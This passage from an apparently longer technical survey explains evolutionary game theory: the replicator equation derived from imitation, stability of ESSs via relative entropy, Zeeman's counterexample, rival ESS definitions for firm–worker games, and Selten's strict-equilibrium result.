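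Weibull (1998) points out in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?* that the spread of better strategies may not make a population better off. When Hawks spread among Doves, the average payoff falls because each new Hawk lowers the payoffs of those it meets. If both players always receive the same payoff, as in the coordination game, the average does rise over time, but it may not reach the highest possible level.

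### The same equation from imitation

The replicator equation also describes populations of fixed size whose members copy each other's strategies. It can therefore apply to workers, who seldom inherit their strategies from a parent and whose survival seldom depends on them.

One derivation comes from Björnerstedt and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*. In the version that Sánchez Carrera summarises, people review their strategies at random moments, and do so more often when they earn less. Suppose a user of strategy i reviews it at the rate α − βu(i, x), where β is positive and α is large enough to keep the rate positive. Whoever reviews then copies a random member of the population, however well or badly that person is doing. Users of i give it up for review at the total rate xᵢ[α − βu(i, x)]. Reviews in the whole population occur at the rate α − βu(x, x), and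 a share xᵢ of them end with someone adopting i. The difference between adoptions and departures is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[α − βu(x, x)] − xᵢ[α − βu(i, x)] = βxᵢ[u(i, x) − u(x, x)].

The constant α cancels, and β affects only the speed. Successful strategies spread in this model because their users are less inclined to abandon them, not because anyone compares two strategies.

Weibull describes a model by Gale, Binmore and Samuelson that gives a reason for assuming that the review rate falls in a straight line. Each person has an aspiration level and copies someone at random if her payoff falls short of it. If aspiration levels are spread evenly over the range of possible payoffs, the chance of falling short declines linearly with the payoff.

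Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for the rule that a person with very little information should use to choose her actions. After each round she sees what one other person did and earned, and she remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag considered only rules that never lower her expected payoff, whatever the available actions yield. The best of these is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

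Let σ be the factor of proportionality. When users of i and j observe each other, the net flow from j to i is σxᵢxⱼ[u(i, x) − u(j, x)], which is negative if j earns more. Adding these flows over all j gives σxᵢ[u(i, x) − u(x, x)], which is again the replicator equation.

Proportionality matters because payoffs depend partly on luck. Suppose one practice always pays 40, while another pays 100 with probability 45% and otherwise nothing. The risky practice pays more on average (45). But if people copy anyone who did better, a user of the safe practice who observes a risky one switches 45% of the time, while a user of the risky practice who observes a safe one switches 55% of the time, so the worse practice takes over. Under Schlag's rule, the corresponding probabilities are proportional to 0.45 × 60 = 27 and 0.55 × 40 = 22. They differ by 5, the difference in average payoffs. *Imitation dynamics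 and the replicator equation* (2024) gives an elementary proof that the replicator equation also emerges when people compare current payoffs and copy only those who did better.

All these derivations replace a random process with its expected course. Schlag proved that a population's actual path stays close to the expected one for any fixed number of rounds if the population is large enough, but this does not guarantee that the two stay close forever. Weibull reports a case from research on reinforcement learning in which two players repeatedly raise the probability of whatever they have just done, by more if it earned a higher payoff. If the adjustments are small, the players follow the replicator equation closely over any bounded period. In the long run, however, each player settles on a single pure strategy, even if all strategies give the same payoff and the replicator equation predicts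 no change.

### Rest points, stability and Nash equilibrium

A *rest point* is a population state in which no strategy's share changes. Under the replicator equation, this happens when every strategy in use earns the same payoff.

A rest point is *Lyapunov stable* if every neighbourhood of it contains a smaller one such that no path starting in the smaller neighbourhood ever leaves the larger. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is Lyapunov stable and every path that starts close enough converges to it. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which the population converges to it.

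Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because all strategies in use at an equilibrium are best replies and therefore earn the same payoff. Some rest points, however, are not Nash equilibria. If every animal is a Dove, the share of Hawks stays at zero, although a Hawk would earn twice as much as a Dove, because reproduction and imitation can only spread strategies that are already in use. For the same reason, any state in which everyone uses the same pure strategy is a rest point, even if that strategy earns much less than another would.

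Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium. Some unused strategy then earns more than the average, and since payoffs change continuously with the shares, it earns more by at least some fixed amount c > 0 in all nearby states. If a few individuals adopt it, their share grows at a rate of at least c for as long as the population stays nearby. The population must eventually leave the neighbourhood, so the rest point is not Lyapunov stable.

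Four states from games already described show that each condition is stricter than the one before it.

| Population state | Rest point | Nash equilibrium | Lyapunov stable | Asymptotically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk–Dove, all Doves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coordination game, one third choose A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rock–paper–scissors, equal thirds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hawk–Dove, half Hawks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

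In the standard rock–paper–scissors game, the average payoff is always zero, and so is the sum of the payoffs to rock, paper and scissors. Under the replicator dynamics, the growth rates of the three shares therefore add up to zero, so the product of the shares never changes. This product is largest when each share is one third. A population that starts near that state circles it forever, without converging to it or drifting away.

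Cressman and Apaloo list two further results as part of the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and if a population starts with every strategy present and converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Neither result implies that a population must converge, as rock–paper–scissors shows.

### Why an ESS is asymptotically stable

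Let p be an ESS, now read as a population state. The proof needs a measure of the distance between p and the current state x that shrinks over time. The ordinary distance between two points does not always shrink, but *relative entropy*, a measure from information theory of how much two distributions differ, does:

D(x) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the strategies that p uses. All of these have positive shares in states close to p, so D is well defined there.

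1. *D is zero at p and positive everywhere else.* For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = xᵢ/pᵢ gives −D(x) = Σ pᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ). The shares xᵢ in this sum add up to at most 1 and the pᵢ add up to exactly 1, so −D(x) is at most zero. It equals zero only if x = p.

2. *The replicator equation determines how D changes.* Since the pᵢ are constants, dD/dt = −Σ pᵢ(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ. The equation replaces (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ with u(i, x) − u(x, x), which gives

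 dD/dt = −[u(p, x) − u(x, x)].

3. *D falls in every state close to p.* An ESS earns more than the population average in every nearby state other than p itself. This is the third form of the definition, local superiority. The bracket is therefore positive and D decreases.

4. *The population stays close.* Take a small neighbourhood of p in which D falls. On its boundary D is at least some positive number d. A population that starts inside with D below d cannot reach the boundary, because D would have to rise. So p is Lyapunov stable.

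5. *The population converges to p.* D keeps falling but can't go below zero, so it approaches some limit. If the limit were positive, the population would remain some distance away from p, where D falls at a rate no smaller than some positive minimum. D would then eventually become negative, which is impossible. The limit is therefore zero, and x converges to p.

In Hawk–Dove, u(p, x) − u(x, x) = 2(h − 1/2)², the expression used earlier to show that playing Hawk half the time is an ESS. It is positive whenever h ≠ 1/2, so D falls from any starting point with both Hawks and Doves. More generally, if an ESS uses every pure strategy, the population converges to it from any state in which all strategies are present, and the game has no other asymptotically stable state.

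Taylor and Jonker had proved a version of the theorem by a different method, for an ESS that meets an extra condition they called regularity. Among other things, regularity requires any strategy the ESS does not use to earn strictly less than the strategies it does use. They argued that this condition loses little generality, because payoffs in a model are only approximations and almost any small change in them breaks an exact tie. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, removed the condition. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) also removed it, in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, using the product of the terms xᵢ^pᵢ. This product rises whenever relative entropy falls, because its logarithm is −D plus a constant.

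However, breaking a tie is not always harmless. Zeeman also analysed Maynard Smith's model of animal conflict and found that Retaliator attracted nearby states only weakly. Small changes to the payoffs could make it a proper attractor, but they also made a mixture of Hawks and Bullies an attractor.

The theorem also depends on continuous time. If generations do not overlap, the population moves in jumps and may overshoot. Taylor and Jonker illustrated this with a version of rock–paper–scissors in which draws carry a small penalty and the even mixture is an ESS. In continuous time the population spirals slowly inwards. In discrete time, each jump follows the direction of a nearly circular path and ends outside the circle. If a win is worth 1 and the penalty for drawing is very small, a small deviation from the ESS grows by about 15% per generation. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Evolutionary stability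 implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights*, proved that an ESS is asymptotically stable in discrete time too if the steps are small enough. Continuous time is therefore a reasonable model when a few people reconsider their strategies at a time, but less so when everyone does at once.

### An attractor that is not an ESS

An asymptotically stable state need not be an ESS. Zeeman's example is a symmetric game with three strategies.

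| Payoff to the row | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 2, so if a third of the population uses each strategy, all three earn 2/3. This state, p, is a Nash equilibrium.

To see what happens nearby, let a and b be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 exceed one third. The share of strategy 3 is then 1/3 − a − b. While a and b are small, their squares and products are negligible, and the replicator equation reduces to

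da/dt = (17a + 22b)/9 and db/dt = −(19a + 23b)/9.

The eigenvalues of this linear system, which determine whether deviations grow or shrink, are (−1 ± i√2)/3. Their real part, −1/3, is negative, so deviations die out and equal thirds is asymptotically stable. Because the eigenvalues also have an imaginary part, the population spirals back to equal thirds. Each turn takes about 13 units of time and reduces a deviation to roughly 1% of its size.

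Now consider a mutant strategy y that moves some probability d from strategy 3 to strategy 1, so that y = (1/3 + d, 1/3, 1/3 − d). Every strategy earns 2/3 against p, so y ties with the residents and the second ESS condition decides. Against y,

- strategy 1 earns 2/3 + 4d,
- strategy 2 earns 2/3 − 8d, and
- strategy 3 earns 2/3 − d.

A resident uses each strategy a third of the time and earns u(p, y) = 2/3 − 5d/3. Compared with a resident, a mutant uses strategy 1 more often by d and strategy 3 less often by d. It therefore earns d[(2/3 + 4d) − (2/3 − d)] = 5d² more. So

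u(p, y) − u(y, y) = −5d²,

whereas an ESS would need this difference to be positive. It is negative for every d other than zero, whether the mutant shifts probability towards strategy 1 or towards strategy 3. Equal thirds is not an ESS, and not even neutrally stable.

The same calculation shows why relative entropy can't prove stability here. If the population itself is in state y, D rises at the rate 5d², so by this measure the population at first moves away from equal thirds before it turns and comes back.

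A quicker argument also shows that equal thirds cannot be an ESS. If everyone uses strategy 1, residents earn 0, while a mutant using strategy 2 earns −3 and one using strategy 3 earns −1. All-1 is therefore a strict equilibrium and attracts nearby states, including some in which all three strategies are present. If equal thirds were an ESS, it would attract every state in which all three are present, because it uses every strategy.

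### Mutants that stay together and mutants that drift apart

The mutant with d = 1/3 uses strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third of the time. If a share ε of the population are mutants and the rest are residents, strategy 1 earns 4ε/3 more than when the three strategies are equally common, strategy 2 earns 8ε/3 less and strategy 3 earns ε/3 less. The mutants' average payoff stays at 2/3, while the residents' falls by 5ε/9.

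If each mutant randomises and passes its whole mixed strategy on to its offspring, the mutants' share ε grows at the rate (5/9)ε(1 − ε), slowly at first, until they have replaced the residents.

Under the replicator equation for pure strategies, however, the mutant group consists of individuals who always use strategy 1 and half as many who always use strategy 2. Those using strategy 1 do well, while those using strategy 2 do badly. The group's average payoff is above the residents', but its members reproduce separately, so the group soon loses its original proportions. With fewer opponents using strategy 2, strategy 1 loses its best source of payoff and declines, and the population spirals back to equal thirds. Taylor and Jonker explained their own similar example this way, and observed that such a group could keep its advantage only if its successful members shared their gains with the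 others to preserve the mix.

An ESS thus resists any single mutant strategy, pure or mixed, that spreads unchanged. A population returns to an asymptotically stable state after any sufficiently small change in the shares of the pure strategies, whatever combination of mutants causes it, but this holds only under the dynamic in question. Cressman and Apaloo report that if individuals can inherit mixed strategies, a population's average behaviour is asymptotically stable under every corresponding version of the replicator equation exactly when it is an ESS.

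The pure-strategy version seems more natural for people who learn by imitation, because a worker can see that a colleague has trained but not that the colleague had a two-thirds probability of training. Taylor and Jonker likewise thought that dynamic stability was the right concept if strategies do not share their gains. They still expected biologists to keep using the ESS, partly because it is simpler and partly because it requires no assumption about how payoffs translate into growth. This second advantage is limited, since their own example of overshooting shows that an ESS can be unstable when the population changes in jumps.

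In a single population with only two pure strategies, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, so either test works for Hawk–Dove or for the start-up partners who work or shirk. Firms and workers in the three workplace games also have only two choices each, but a worker's payoff depends on what firms do, and a change in the share of workers who train does not directly change the payoff from training.

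## What counts as a mutant when there are two populations

In Hawk–Dove, an excess of Hawks corrects itself because Hawks then meet more Hawks and earn less. Shirking workers never meet one another, so if half of firms monitor, a worker who shirks expects a payoff of 2 whether a quarter of workers shirk or nearly all do. The definition of an ESS relies on meetings between mutants to break ties, so theorists have had to change it for games between two populations, and their versions do not always agree.

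Write W(x, y) for xᵀAy, the expected payoff of a worker when workers use x and firms use y, and F(x, y) for xᵀBy, the expected payoff of a firm. Suppose that a share ε of workers switch from x to a mutant strategy x′, and a share δ of firms switch from y to y′. A resident worker then earns more than a mutant worker by

(1 − δ)[W(x, y) − W(x′, y)] + δ[W(x, y′) − W(x′, y′)],

and a resident firm earns more than a mutant firm by

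(1 − ε)[F(x, y) − F(x, y′)] + ε[F(x′, y) − F(x′, y′)].

The workers' formula does not include ε, the share of mutant workers, because mutants in one population can affect only the comparison between the two kinds of player in the other. If no firms mutate, δ is zero and the second bracket disappears, so a mutant worker who ties with the residents continues to do so however many such mutants there are. The economist Herbert Gintis, whom Sánchez Carrera quotes, objected that in an asymmetric game "it makes no sense to say that a mutant meets its own type".

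The invasion barrier also works differently, because the behaviour of each population protects the other's strategy. In the training game's better equilibrium, all workers train and all firms innovate. Skilled workers earn more than unskilled ones as long as fewer than 40% of firms stop innovating, and innovative firms earn more than the others as long as fewer than half of workers skip training. A single barrier that covers both populations is the smaller of the two, 40%. At the worse equilibrium the corresponding limits are 60% and 50%, so the barrier is 50%.

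### Plans for both roles

One remedy is to return to a single population and assign the roles by chance. Maynard Smith and Parker did this for animal contests, such as those between a territory's owner and an intruder, in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). In their model, a strategy specifies what an animal does in each role, and the genes for strategies are assumed to be independent of whatever determines the roles. A mutant can then meet another mutant of its own type, with one as the owner and the other as the intruder.

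Roles can change the outcome even if they do not affect payoffs. In the earlier Hawk–Dove game, suppose that residents play Hawk as owners and Dove as intruders. They never fight, and each earns 1 on average. A mutant that ignores roles and plays Hawk half the time earns 3/2 as an owner and −1/2 as an intruder, an average of 1/2. The residents' plan is an ESS, and so is the opposite plan of attacking as an intruder and yielding as an owner. Playing Hawk half the time regardless of role is no longer an ESS. In a population that does this, mutants that respect ownership earn 1/2 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. But the mutants earn 1 against each other, while residents earn only 1/2 against them.

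For firms and workers, a role-conditioned strategy is a pair (x, y): use x if you are the worker and y if you are the firm. If both roles are equally likely, the plan (x′, y′) earns ½W(x′, y) + ½F(x, y′) against residents who use (x, y). The two ESS conditions, multiplied by two, become

1. W(x, y) + F(x, y) ≥ W(x′, y) + F(x, y′) for every plan (x′, y′).
2. If the two sides are equal for some plan other than (x, y), then W(x, y′) + F(x′, y) > W(x′, y′) + F(x′, y′).

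Geritz (2011) writes the second condition this way in his lecture notes. The first condition still implies a Nash equilibrium, because the possible mutants include plans that differ from the residents' plan in only one role.

In 1980, Reinhard Selten applied the ESS to asymmetric games in this way. As *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) recounts, a plan is an ESS exactly when it is a strict equilibrium of the original game.

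Role-conditioned plans, which specify an action for each role, suit animals that own a territory one day and intrude on another the next. They suit employment less well, since most workers will never run a firm and so never use half of their plan. If both halves are copied together, as role-conditioning assumes, a plan that does badly for workers could survive by doing well for firms. But when workers copy workers and firms copy firms, the halves spread separately.

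### Adding up the payoffs of both populations

Peter Taylor, who had introduced the replicator equation with Jonker, kept the two populations separate. In 1979 Taylor, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player*, proposed a definition for games in which each type has its own strategies. It compares the residents of both types, taken together, with the mutants of both types. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, call this the "sum" definition. In its neighbourhood form, which corresponds to local superiority in a single population, it requires

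W(x, y′) + F(x′, y) > W(x′, y′) + F(x′, y′)

for every pair (x′, y′) close to (x, y), other than (x, y) itself. Here x′ and y′ describe the state of the two populations after a small disturbance, so the residents must earn more than the average when one adds the two populations' payoffs.

The second condition for role-conditioned plans contains the same inequality. If members of each population meet only members of the other, the same states therefore satisfy both definitions, although the definitions describe different situations.

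Adding payoffs makes some sense in the case Taylor discussed, a model of parents who may desert their mates, because males and females both contribute to the same offspring. Firms and workers have no such common measure. If firms' payoffs are in thousands of euros and workers' are in units of well-being, the sum depends on the choice of units. The relative numbers of mutants matter too. Dubey and colleagues show that the neighbourhood form agrees with a definition based on invasion barriers if mutants make up the same share of both populations. If mutant firms were ten times as common as mutant workers, a tie-breaking loss for workers would count ten times as much.

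### Ahead in both populations, or in at least one

One can avoid adding payoffs by comparing residents with mutants in each population separately. A strict version requires the residents to be ahead on both sides:

W(x, y′) > W(x′, y′) **and** F(x′, y) > F(x′, y′)

for every nearby pair in which x′ differs from x and y′ differs from y. Dubey and colleagues call this the "and" definition. It cannot allow disturbances that affect only one population. If x′ equalled x, the first inequality would compare a strategy with itself, and no state of any game would pass.

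The restriction matters when there are ties. Suppose a firm and a worker each get 1 unless both use their second strategy, when each gets 0. Everyone uses the first strategy. If a few workers switch to the second, they still get 1, so they tie with the residents. If a few firms switch as well, mutants in each population sometimes meet mutants from the other and get 0, where a resident would have got 1. Residents therefore do better than mutants in both populations whenever both contain mutants, and the state meets the restricted definition. It fails the sum definition, which also covers the case where only workers mutate and tie with the residents.

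Ross Cressman proposed a weaker requirement, the *two-species ESS*. Residents need to be ahead in at least one population:

W(x, y′) > W(x′, y′) **or** F(x′, y) > F(x′, y′)

for every nearby pair other than (x, y). The idea is that two groups of mutants should not be able to profit from each other at the same time. Cressman wanted a definition that mixed strategies could satisfy, because mixed states can be asymptotically stable when members of a population also interact among themselves.

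How strict this definition is depends on which mutants one admits, even though the word "or" makes it look lenient. If only workers mutate, then y′ equals y and the firms' inequality cannot hold, so resident workers must earn strictly more than the mutants. Dubey and colleagues call the reading that admits mutants in just one population the "face-value" reading, and in a game between two separate populations only strict equilibria satisfy it. Their alternative, the "simultaneous deviation" reading, covers only disturbances that affect both populations, and weak and mixed equilibria can satisfy it.

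Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund defined a *Nash–Pareto pair* for the second kind of disturbance. It is a Nash equilibrium (x, y) that meets a condition for every x′ and y′ that both tie with the residents at the equilibrium. If mutant workers earn more than resident workers against y′, so that W(x′, y′) > W(x, y′), then mutant firms must earn less than resident firms against x′, so that F(x′, y′) < F(x′, y). The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A joint deviation that benefits one side therefore hurts the other. Dubey and colleagues note that a Nash–Pareto pair may leave both comparisons tied, whereas the "or" definition of a two-species ESS requires at least one strict inequality.

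### Merging firms and workers into one population

Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera (2010), in *On evolutionarily stable strategies and replicator dynamics in asymmetric two-population games*, offered another definition along with a way of turning the two-population game into a symmetric one. Sánchez Carrera gives the formulas in his thesis. Let mutants using x̄ and ȳ enter the two populations, so that the states after entry are

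xₑ = (1 − ε)x + εx̄ and yₑ = (1 − ε)y + εȳ.

The pair (x, y) is an ESS if, for every x̄ and ȳ and every small enough ε,

W(x, yₑ) > W(x′, yₑ) for every other x′, and F(xₑ, y) > F(xₑ, y′) for every other y′.

This post-entry definition resembles the "and" definition, except that it allows ȳ to equal y. In that case firms do not change, and the first inequality becomes W(x, y) > W(x′, y). Taken literally, the definition therefore accepts only strict equilibria. Excluding that case and the corresponding one for workers would give the "and" definition.

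Sánchez Carrera also uses the term "ESS against the field". In a game against the field, each player's payoff depends on what everyone is doing rather than on a particular opponent. An ESS against the field earns more than any mutant once the mutants have entered. With random matching, this is the ordinary definition, because the average payoff over opponents equals the payoff against the whole mix. For a worker in a two-population game, the field consists of firms, so the condition becomes the pair of inequalities above. In one of his models, leaders hire followers who can pay for training, and both the high-level and the low-level equilibrium are evolutionarily stable against the field. Confusingly, he also writes of agents who "play against the field" when they imitate the skilled minority to escape a poverty trap.

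The symmetric version of the game merges firms and workers into one large population whose members meet at random. Its strategies are those of both sides together. In the training game, a member can be a skilled worker, an unskilled worker, an innovative firm or a non-innovative firm. The payoff matrix has four blocks:

| | Meets a worker | Meets a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0 | A |
| Firm | Bᵀ | 0 |

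In the merged game, two workers who meet get nothing, and so do two firms. Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera (2011) write in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Replicator Dynamics in Asymmetric Two-Population Games* that the equilibria and stationary states of the original game can be studied by analysing the merged one.

Sánchez Carrera uses the term "symmetric version" for both the merged game and Gintis's proposal to assign roles by chance, but the two games are different. In Gintis's version, chance fixes the roles, so a mutant can only change what it does in each role. In the merged game, being a worker or a firm is part of the strategy, and a mutant can switch sides. An equilibrium that includes both workers and firms must therefore make them equally well off.

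Let λ be the share of workers in the merged population. A worker meets a firm with probability 1 − λ and expects (1 − λ)W(x, y), while a firm expects λF(x, y). These are equal when

λ = W(x, y) / [W(x, y) + F(x, y)].

At the better equilibrium of the training game, workers get 5 and firms get 10, so a third of the merged population must be workers (λ = 1/3) for both roles to have the same expected payoff, 10/3. If a mutant is a worker with some other probability λ′, residents do better against it than it does against itself, by 15(λ − λ′)². Mutants that skip training as workers or do not innovate as firms earn less than residents even while they are rare. The equilibrium is therefore an ESS of the merged game. The worse equilibrium, where workers get 2, firms get 6 and a quarter of the population are workers, is also an ESS.

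Now suppose that the state gives every worker a benefit worth 5, whether she trains or not. This doesn't change any worker's incentive to train, and every definition so far gives the same results as before. But workers at the better equilibrium now get 10, as much as firms, and the share of workers in the merged game has to rise from a third to a half.

Larger constants can change whether the equilibrium is an ESS of the merged game. Subtracting 6 from every payoff that workers receive from firms leaves workers with −1 and firms with 10 at the better equilibrium. No mix of workers and firms then makes both equally well off, so the merged game has no corresponding equilibrium in which both are present. Subtracting 20 from the payoffs of both sides instead leaves them with −15 and −10. An equilibrium exists with 60% workers, but it is not an ESS. Mutants who are always workers get −6 against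 residents, the same as residents do, but they get 0 against each other, while a resident expects −4 against them. These problems arise because the two blocks of zeros stay at zero when the other payoffs change.

Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera state that every Nash equilibrium of the original game corresponds to a symmetric equilibrium of the merged one. This can hold with both populations present only if the payoffs of firms and workers have the same sign or are both zero. Adding constants to the payoffs can always meet this condition, but the choice of constants then determines λ, which has no counterpart in the original game.

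A definition of stability can compare the two sides' payoffs without causing this problem. In *Static Stability in Games*, Milchtaich (2020) defines stability by the total amount players would gain or lose if they moved one at a time from one combination of strategies to another, averaged over the orders in which they could move. His definition compares *changes* in payoffs between players, so adding a constant to one side's payoffs has no effect, though multiplying only one side's payoffs does affect the total. With mixed strategies allowed, a combination in a finite asymmetric game is stable in his sense exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. The merged game compares *levels* of payoff, which is reasonable only if people actually choose whether to be a firm or a worker.

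### Verdicts in the three workplace games

The neighbourhood forms all use the residents' advantage among workers, W(x, y′) − W(x′, y′), and their advantage among firms, F(x′, y) − F(x′, y′). When each population has two strategies, the residents' advantage in a population equals the distance that population has moved from the resident state, multiplied by the payoff difference between its two strategies.

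In the table, p is the share of workers who train and q is the share of firms that innovate. In the monitoring game, s is the share of workers who shirk and m is the share of firms that monitor. In the wage-offer game, a is the share of workers who accept any offer and l is the share of firms that offer the low wage. All these shares refer to the disturbed state.

| Resident state | Workers' advantage | Firms' advantage |
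|---|---|---|
| Training: all train, all innovate | (1 − p)(5q − 3) | (1 − q)(8p − 4) |
| Training: none train, none innovate | p(3 − 5q) | q(4 − 8p) |
| Training: p = 1/2, q = 3/5 | −5(p − 1/2)(q − 3/5) | −8(p − 1/2)(q − 3/5) |
| Monitoring: s = 1/4, m = 1/2 | 4(s − 1/4)(m − 1/2) | −4(s − 1/4)(m − 1/2) |
| Wage offer: all pay high, all reject low | −al | l(2 − 3a) |

At the two pure equilibria of the training game, residents earn more than mutants in every population with a few mutants. For example, if 10% of workers skip training and 10% of firms do not innovate, a skilled worker earns 4.4 and an unskilled one 2.9, while an innovative firm earns 9.2 and a non-innovative one 6.

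The training game's mixed equilibrium fails every test. If slightly more than half of workers train and slightly more than 60% of firms innovate, the residents' advantage is negative in both populations, because the workers and firms who have moved towards training and innovation benefit from each other.

| Definition | Training: all train and innovate | Training: none do | Training: mixed | Monitoring: mixed | Wage offer: all pay high, all reject low |
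|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-conditioned ESS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Summed payoffs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ahead in both populations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ahead in at least one, one-sided mutants allowed | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ahead in at least one, mutants on both sides only | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Nash–Pareto pair | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** | **Yes** |
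| Post-entry definition | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| ESS of the merged game | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In the monitoring game, when both populations have moved away from equilibrium, mutants always do better than residents in one population and worse in the other. If more workers shirk and more firms monitor than at equilibrium, the extra shirkers do worse than resident workers, but the extra monitors do better than resident firms. If more workers shirk but fewer firms monitor, the mutant workers do better than residents and the mutant firms do worse. The equilibrium therefore meets the requirement for a Nash–Pareto pair, that one side's mutants can gain only if the other side's lose. The "and" definition rejects it because one group of residents always does worse than the mutants in its population.

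The summed advantage in this game is exactly zero, so the state also fails the sum definition. The sum is zero only because of the particular payoffs chosen. Doubling all the firms' payoffs would make it −4(s − 1/4)(m − 1/2), which is positive for some disturbances and negative for others. The state would still fail the sum definition, and with role-conditioned plans it would no longer even be neutrally stable.

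The verdict can change if workers also affect each other. Suppose that shirkers use their time for side jobs, which pay less when many people compete for them, and that supervisors cost more when many firms want them. In the simplest version, the payoff from shirking falls by s − 1/4 and the payoff from monitoring falls by m − 1/2. The equilibrium shares stay the same, but the workers' advantage gains a term (s − 1/4)² and the firms' advantage a term (m − 1/2)². Their sum is now

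(s − 1/4)² + (m − 1/2)²,

which is positive in every other state. The mixed state thus satisfies Taylor's definition. It also satisfies Cressman's, one-sided mutants included, because two numbers with a positive sum cannot both be zero or negative. It still fails the "and" definition, since one side may be behind while the other is further ahead. Dubey and colleagues likewise find that mixed states can be two-species ESSs once members of the same population interact, without any restriction on the mutants.

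The wage-offer state shows how much the choice of mutants can matter. The two kinds of worker earn the same only while every firm pays the high wage. If a few firms offer the low wage, a worker who accepts any offer earns l more on average than a resident worker, where l is the share of firms offering the low wage. But as long as few workers accept low offers, the firms that make those offers earn less than resident firms, which is enough for stability under the simultaneous-deviation reading.

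On the same reading, every state in which all firms pay the high wage and more than a third of workers would refuse a low one also meets the definition, including the state in which only half would refuse. If the share who would refuse falls from 60% to 59% while all firms keep paying the high wage, the new state still meets the definition, and nothing pushes the share back to 60%. Meeting the definition therefore shows only that mutants in the two populations cannot both profit, not that a strategy resists displacement by rare mutants.

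That weaker property still distinguishes the monitoring game's mixed equilibrium from the training game's. Dubey and colleagues defend considering only two-sided disturbances by arguing that mixed states can be asymptotically stable under dynamics other than the replicator equation. Balkenborg and Schlag, in *Evolutionary Stability in Asymmetric Population Games*, also study mutants that enter both populations at once. But workers and firms experiment independently, and when mutants are rare, one population will often have some while the other has none. To cover such cases, a definition of resistance to invasion has to include mutants in one population alone.

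## Why only strict equilibria resist invasion

Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that a mixed ESS was likely when the contestants are in the same position, but added that most real contests are probably asymmetric. In asymmetric contests a mixed ESS is impossible. Selten first argued this in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980). His argument implies that a role-conditioned strategy is an ESS if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

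### The proof

Suppose residents use the plan (x, y), playing x as workers and y as firms. If (x, y) is a strict equilibrium, a mutant plan earns less than the residents' plan in any role where the two differ and the same in any role where they don't. The mutant plan therefore earns less in total, so (x, y) is an ESS.

The converse takes a little longer. Geritz proves it by contradiction, with a mutant that differs from the residents in one role only.

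1. Suppose that (x, y) is an ESS but not a strict equilibrium. An ESS is a Nash equilibrium, so no change of strategy pays, but some change must cost nothing. Say that it is a change by workers, from x to x′, so that W(x′, y) = W(x, y).
2. Consider mutants with the plan (x′, y). Against residents they earn as much as residents do in both roles. The first ESS condition therefore holds as an equality, and the second has to break the tie.
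3. The second condition requires W(x, y) + F(x′, y) > W(x′, y) + F(x′, y). The term F(x′, y) is the same on both sides, because mutants and residents behave identically as firms. What remains is W(x, y) > W(x′, y), which contradicts the tie in step 1.

In the monitoring game, residents shirk a quarter of the time as workers and monitor half the time as firms. Suppose a share ε of the population are mutants that always shirk as workers but monitor as often as residents do. Everyone earns 2 as a worker. As a firm, everyone earns 0.5 against a resident worker and −2.5 against a mutant one. Residents and mutants therefore both average 1.25 − 1.5ε, so the mutants harm residents as much as themselves. In Hawk–Dove, by contrast, mutant Hawks do worse than residents because they fight one another more often. Mutants that deviate only as workers don't face this disadvantage, because workers play only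 against firms, and mutant firms behave like resident ones.

In a mixed equilibrium, each pure strategy in the mixture earns as much as the mixture itself. Because of this tie, no mixed equilibrium is an ESS. The monitoring game has only mixed equilibria, so it has no ESS. Pure equilibria with ties are not ESSs either, including the one in the wage-offer game where every firm pays the high wage and every worker would reject a low one.

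Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki reach the same conclusion more quickly. They define a pair of strategies as an ESS only if every mutant earns strictly less in its own role. A mixed equilibrium fails this definition because each pure strategy in the mixture earns as much as the mixture itself. But the definition assumes what Selten proved. He started from the original ESS, which allows a resident strategy to tie with a mutant against residents if it does better than the mutant against mutants, and showed that this allowance never makes a tied strategy stable in asymmetric games.

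In the literature on firms and workers, the result is sometimes stated as a claim that a mixed strategy is an ESS if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. This is true only if "mixed strategy" includes pure strategies. No equilibrium in which a population really mixes is strict, so the wording can mislead readers into looking for a mixed ESS that cannot exist.

In *Interaction and imitation in a world of Quixotes and Sanchos*, Cabo and García-González call Selten's result "somewhat unsatisfactory", since many games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whether the result applies to a labour market depends on three premises: everyone knows their role and never meets anyone in the same role, payoffs depend only on what the other side does, and a mutant that does only as well as the incumbents counts as a successful invader.

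### When roles are unclear

Selten's premise about roles, which he called information asymmetry, holds whenever two opponents always have different roles, even if they know little else about each other. A worker need not know what kind of firm she faces, as long as she never faces another worker.

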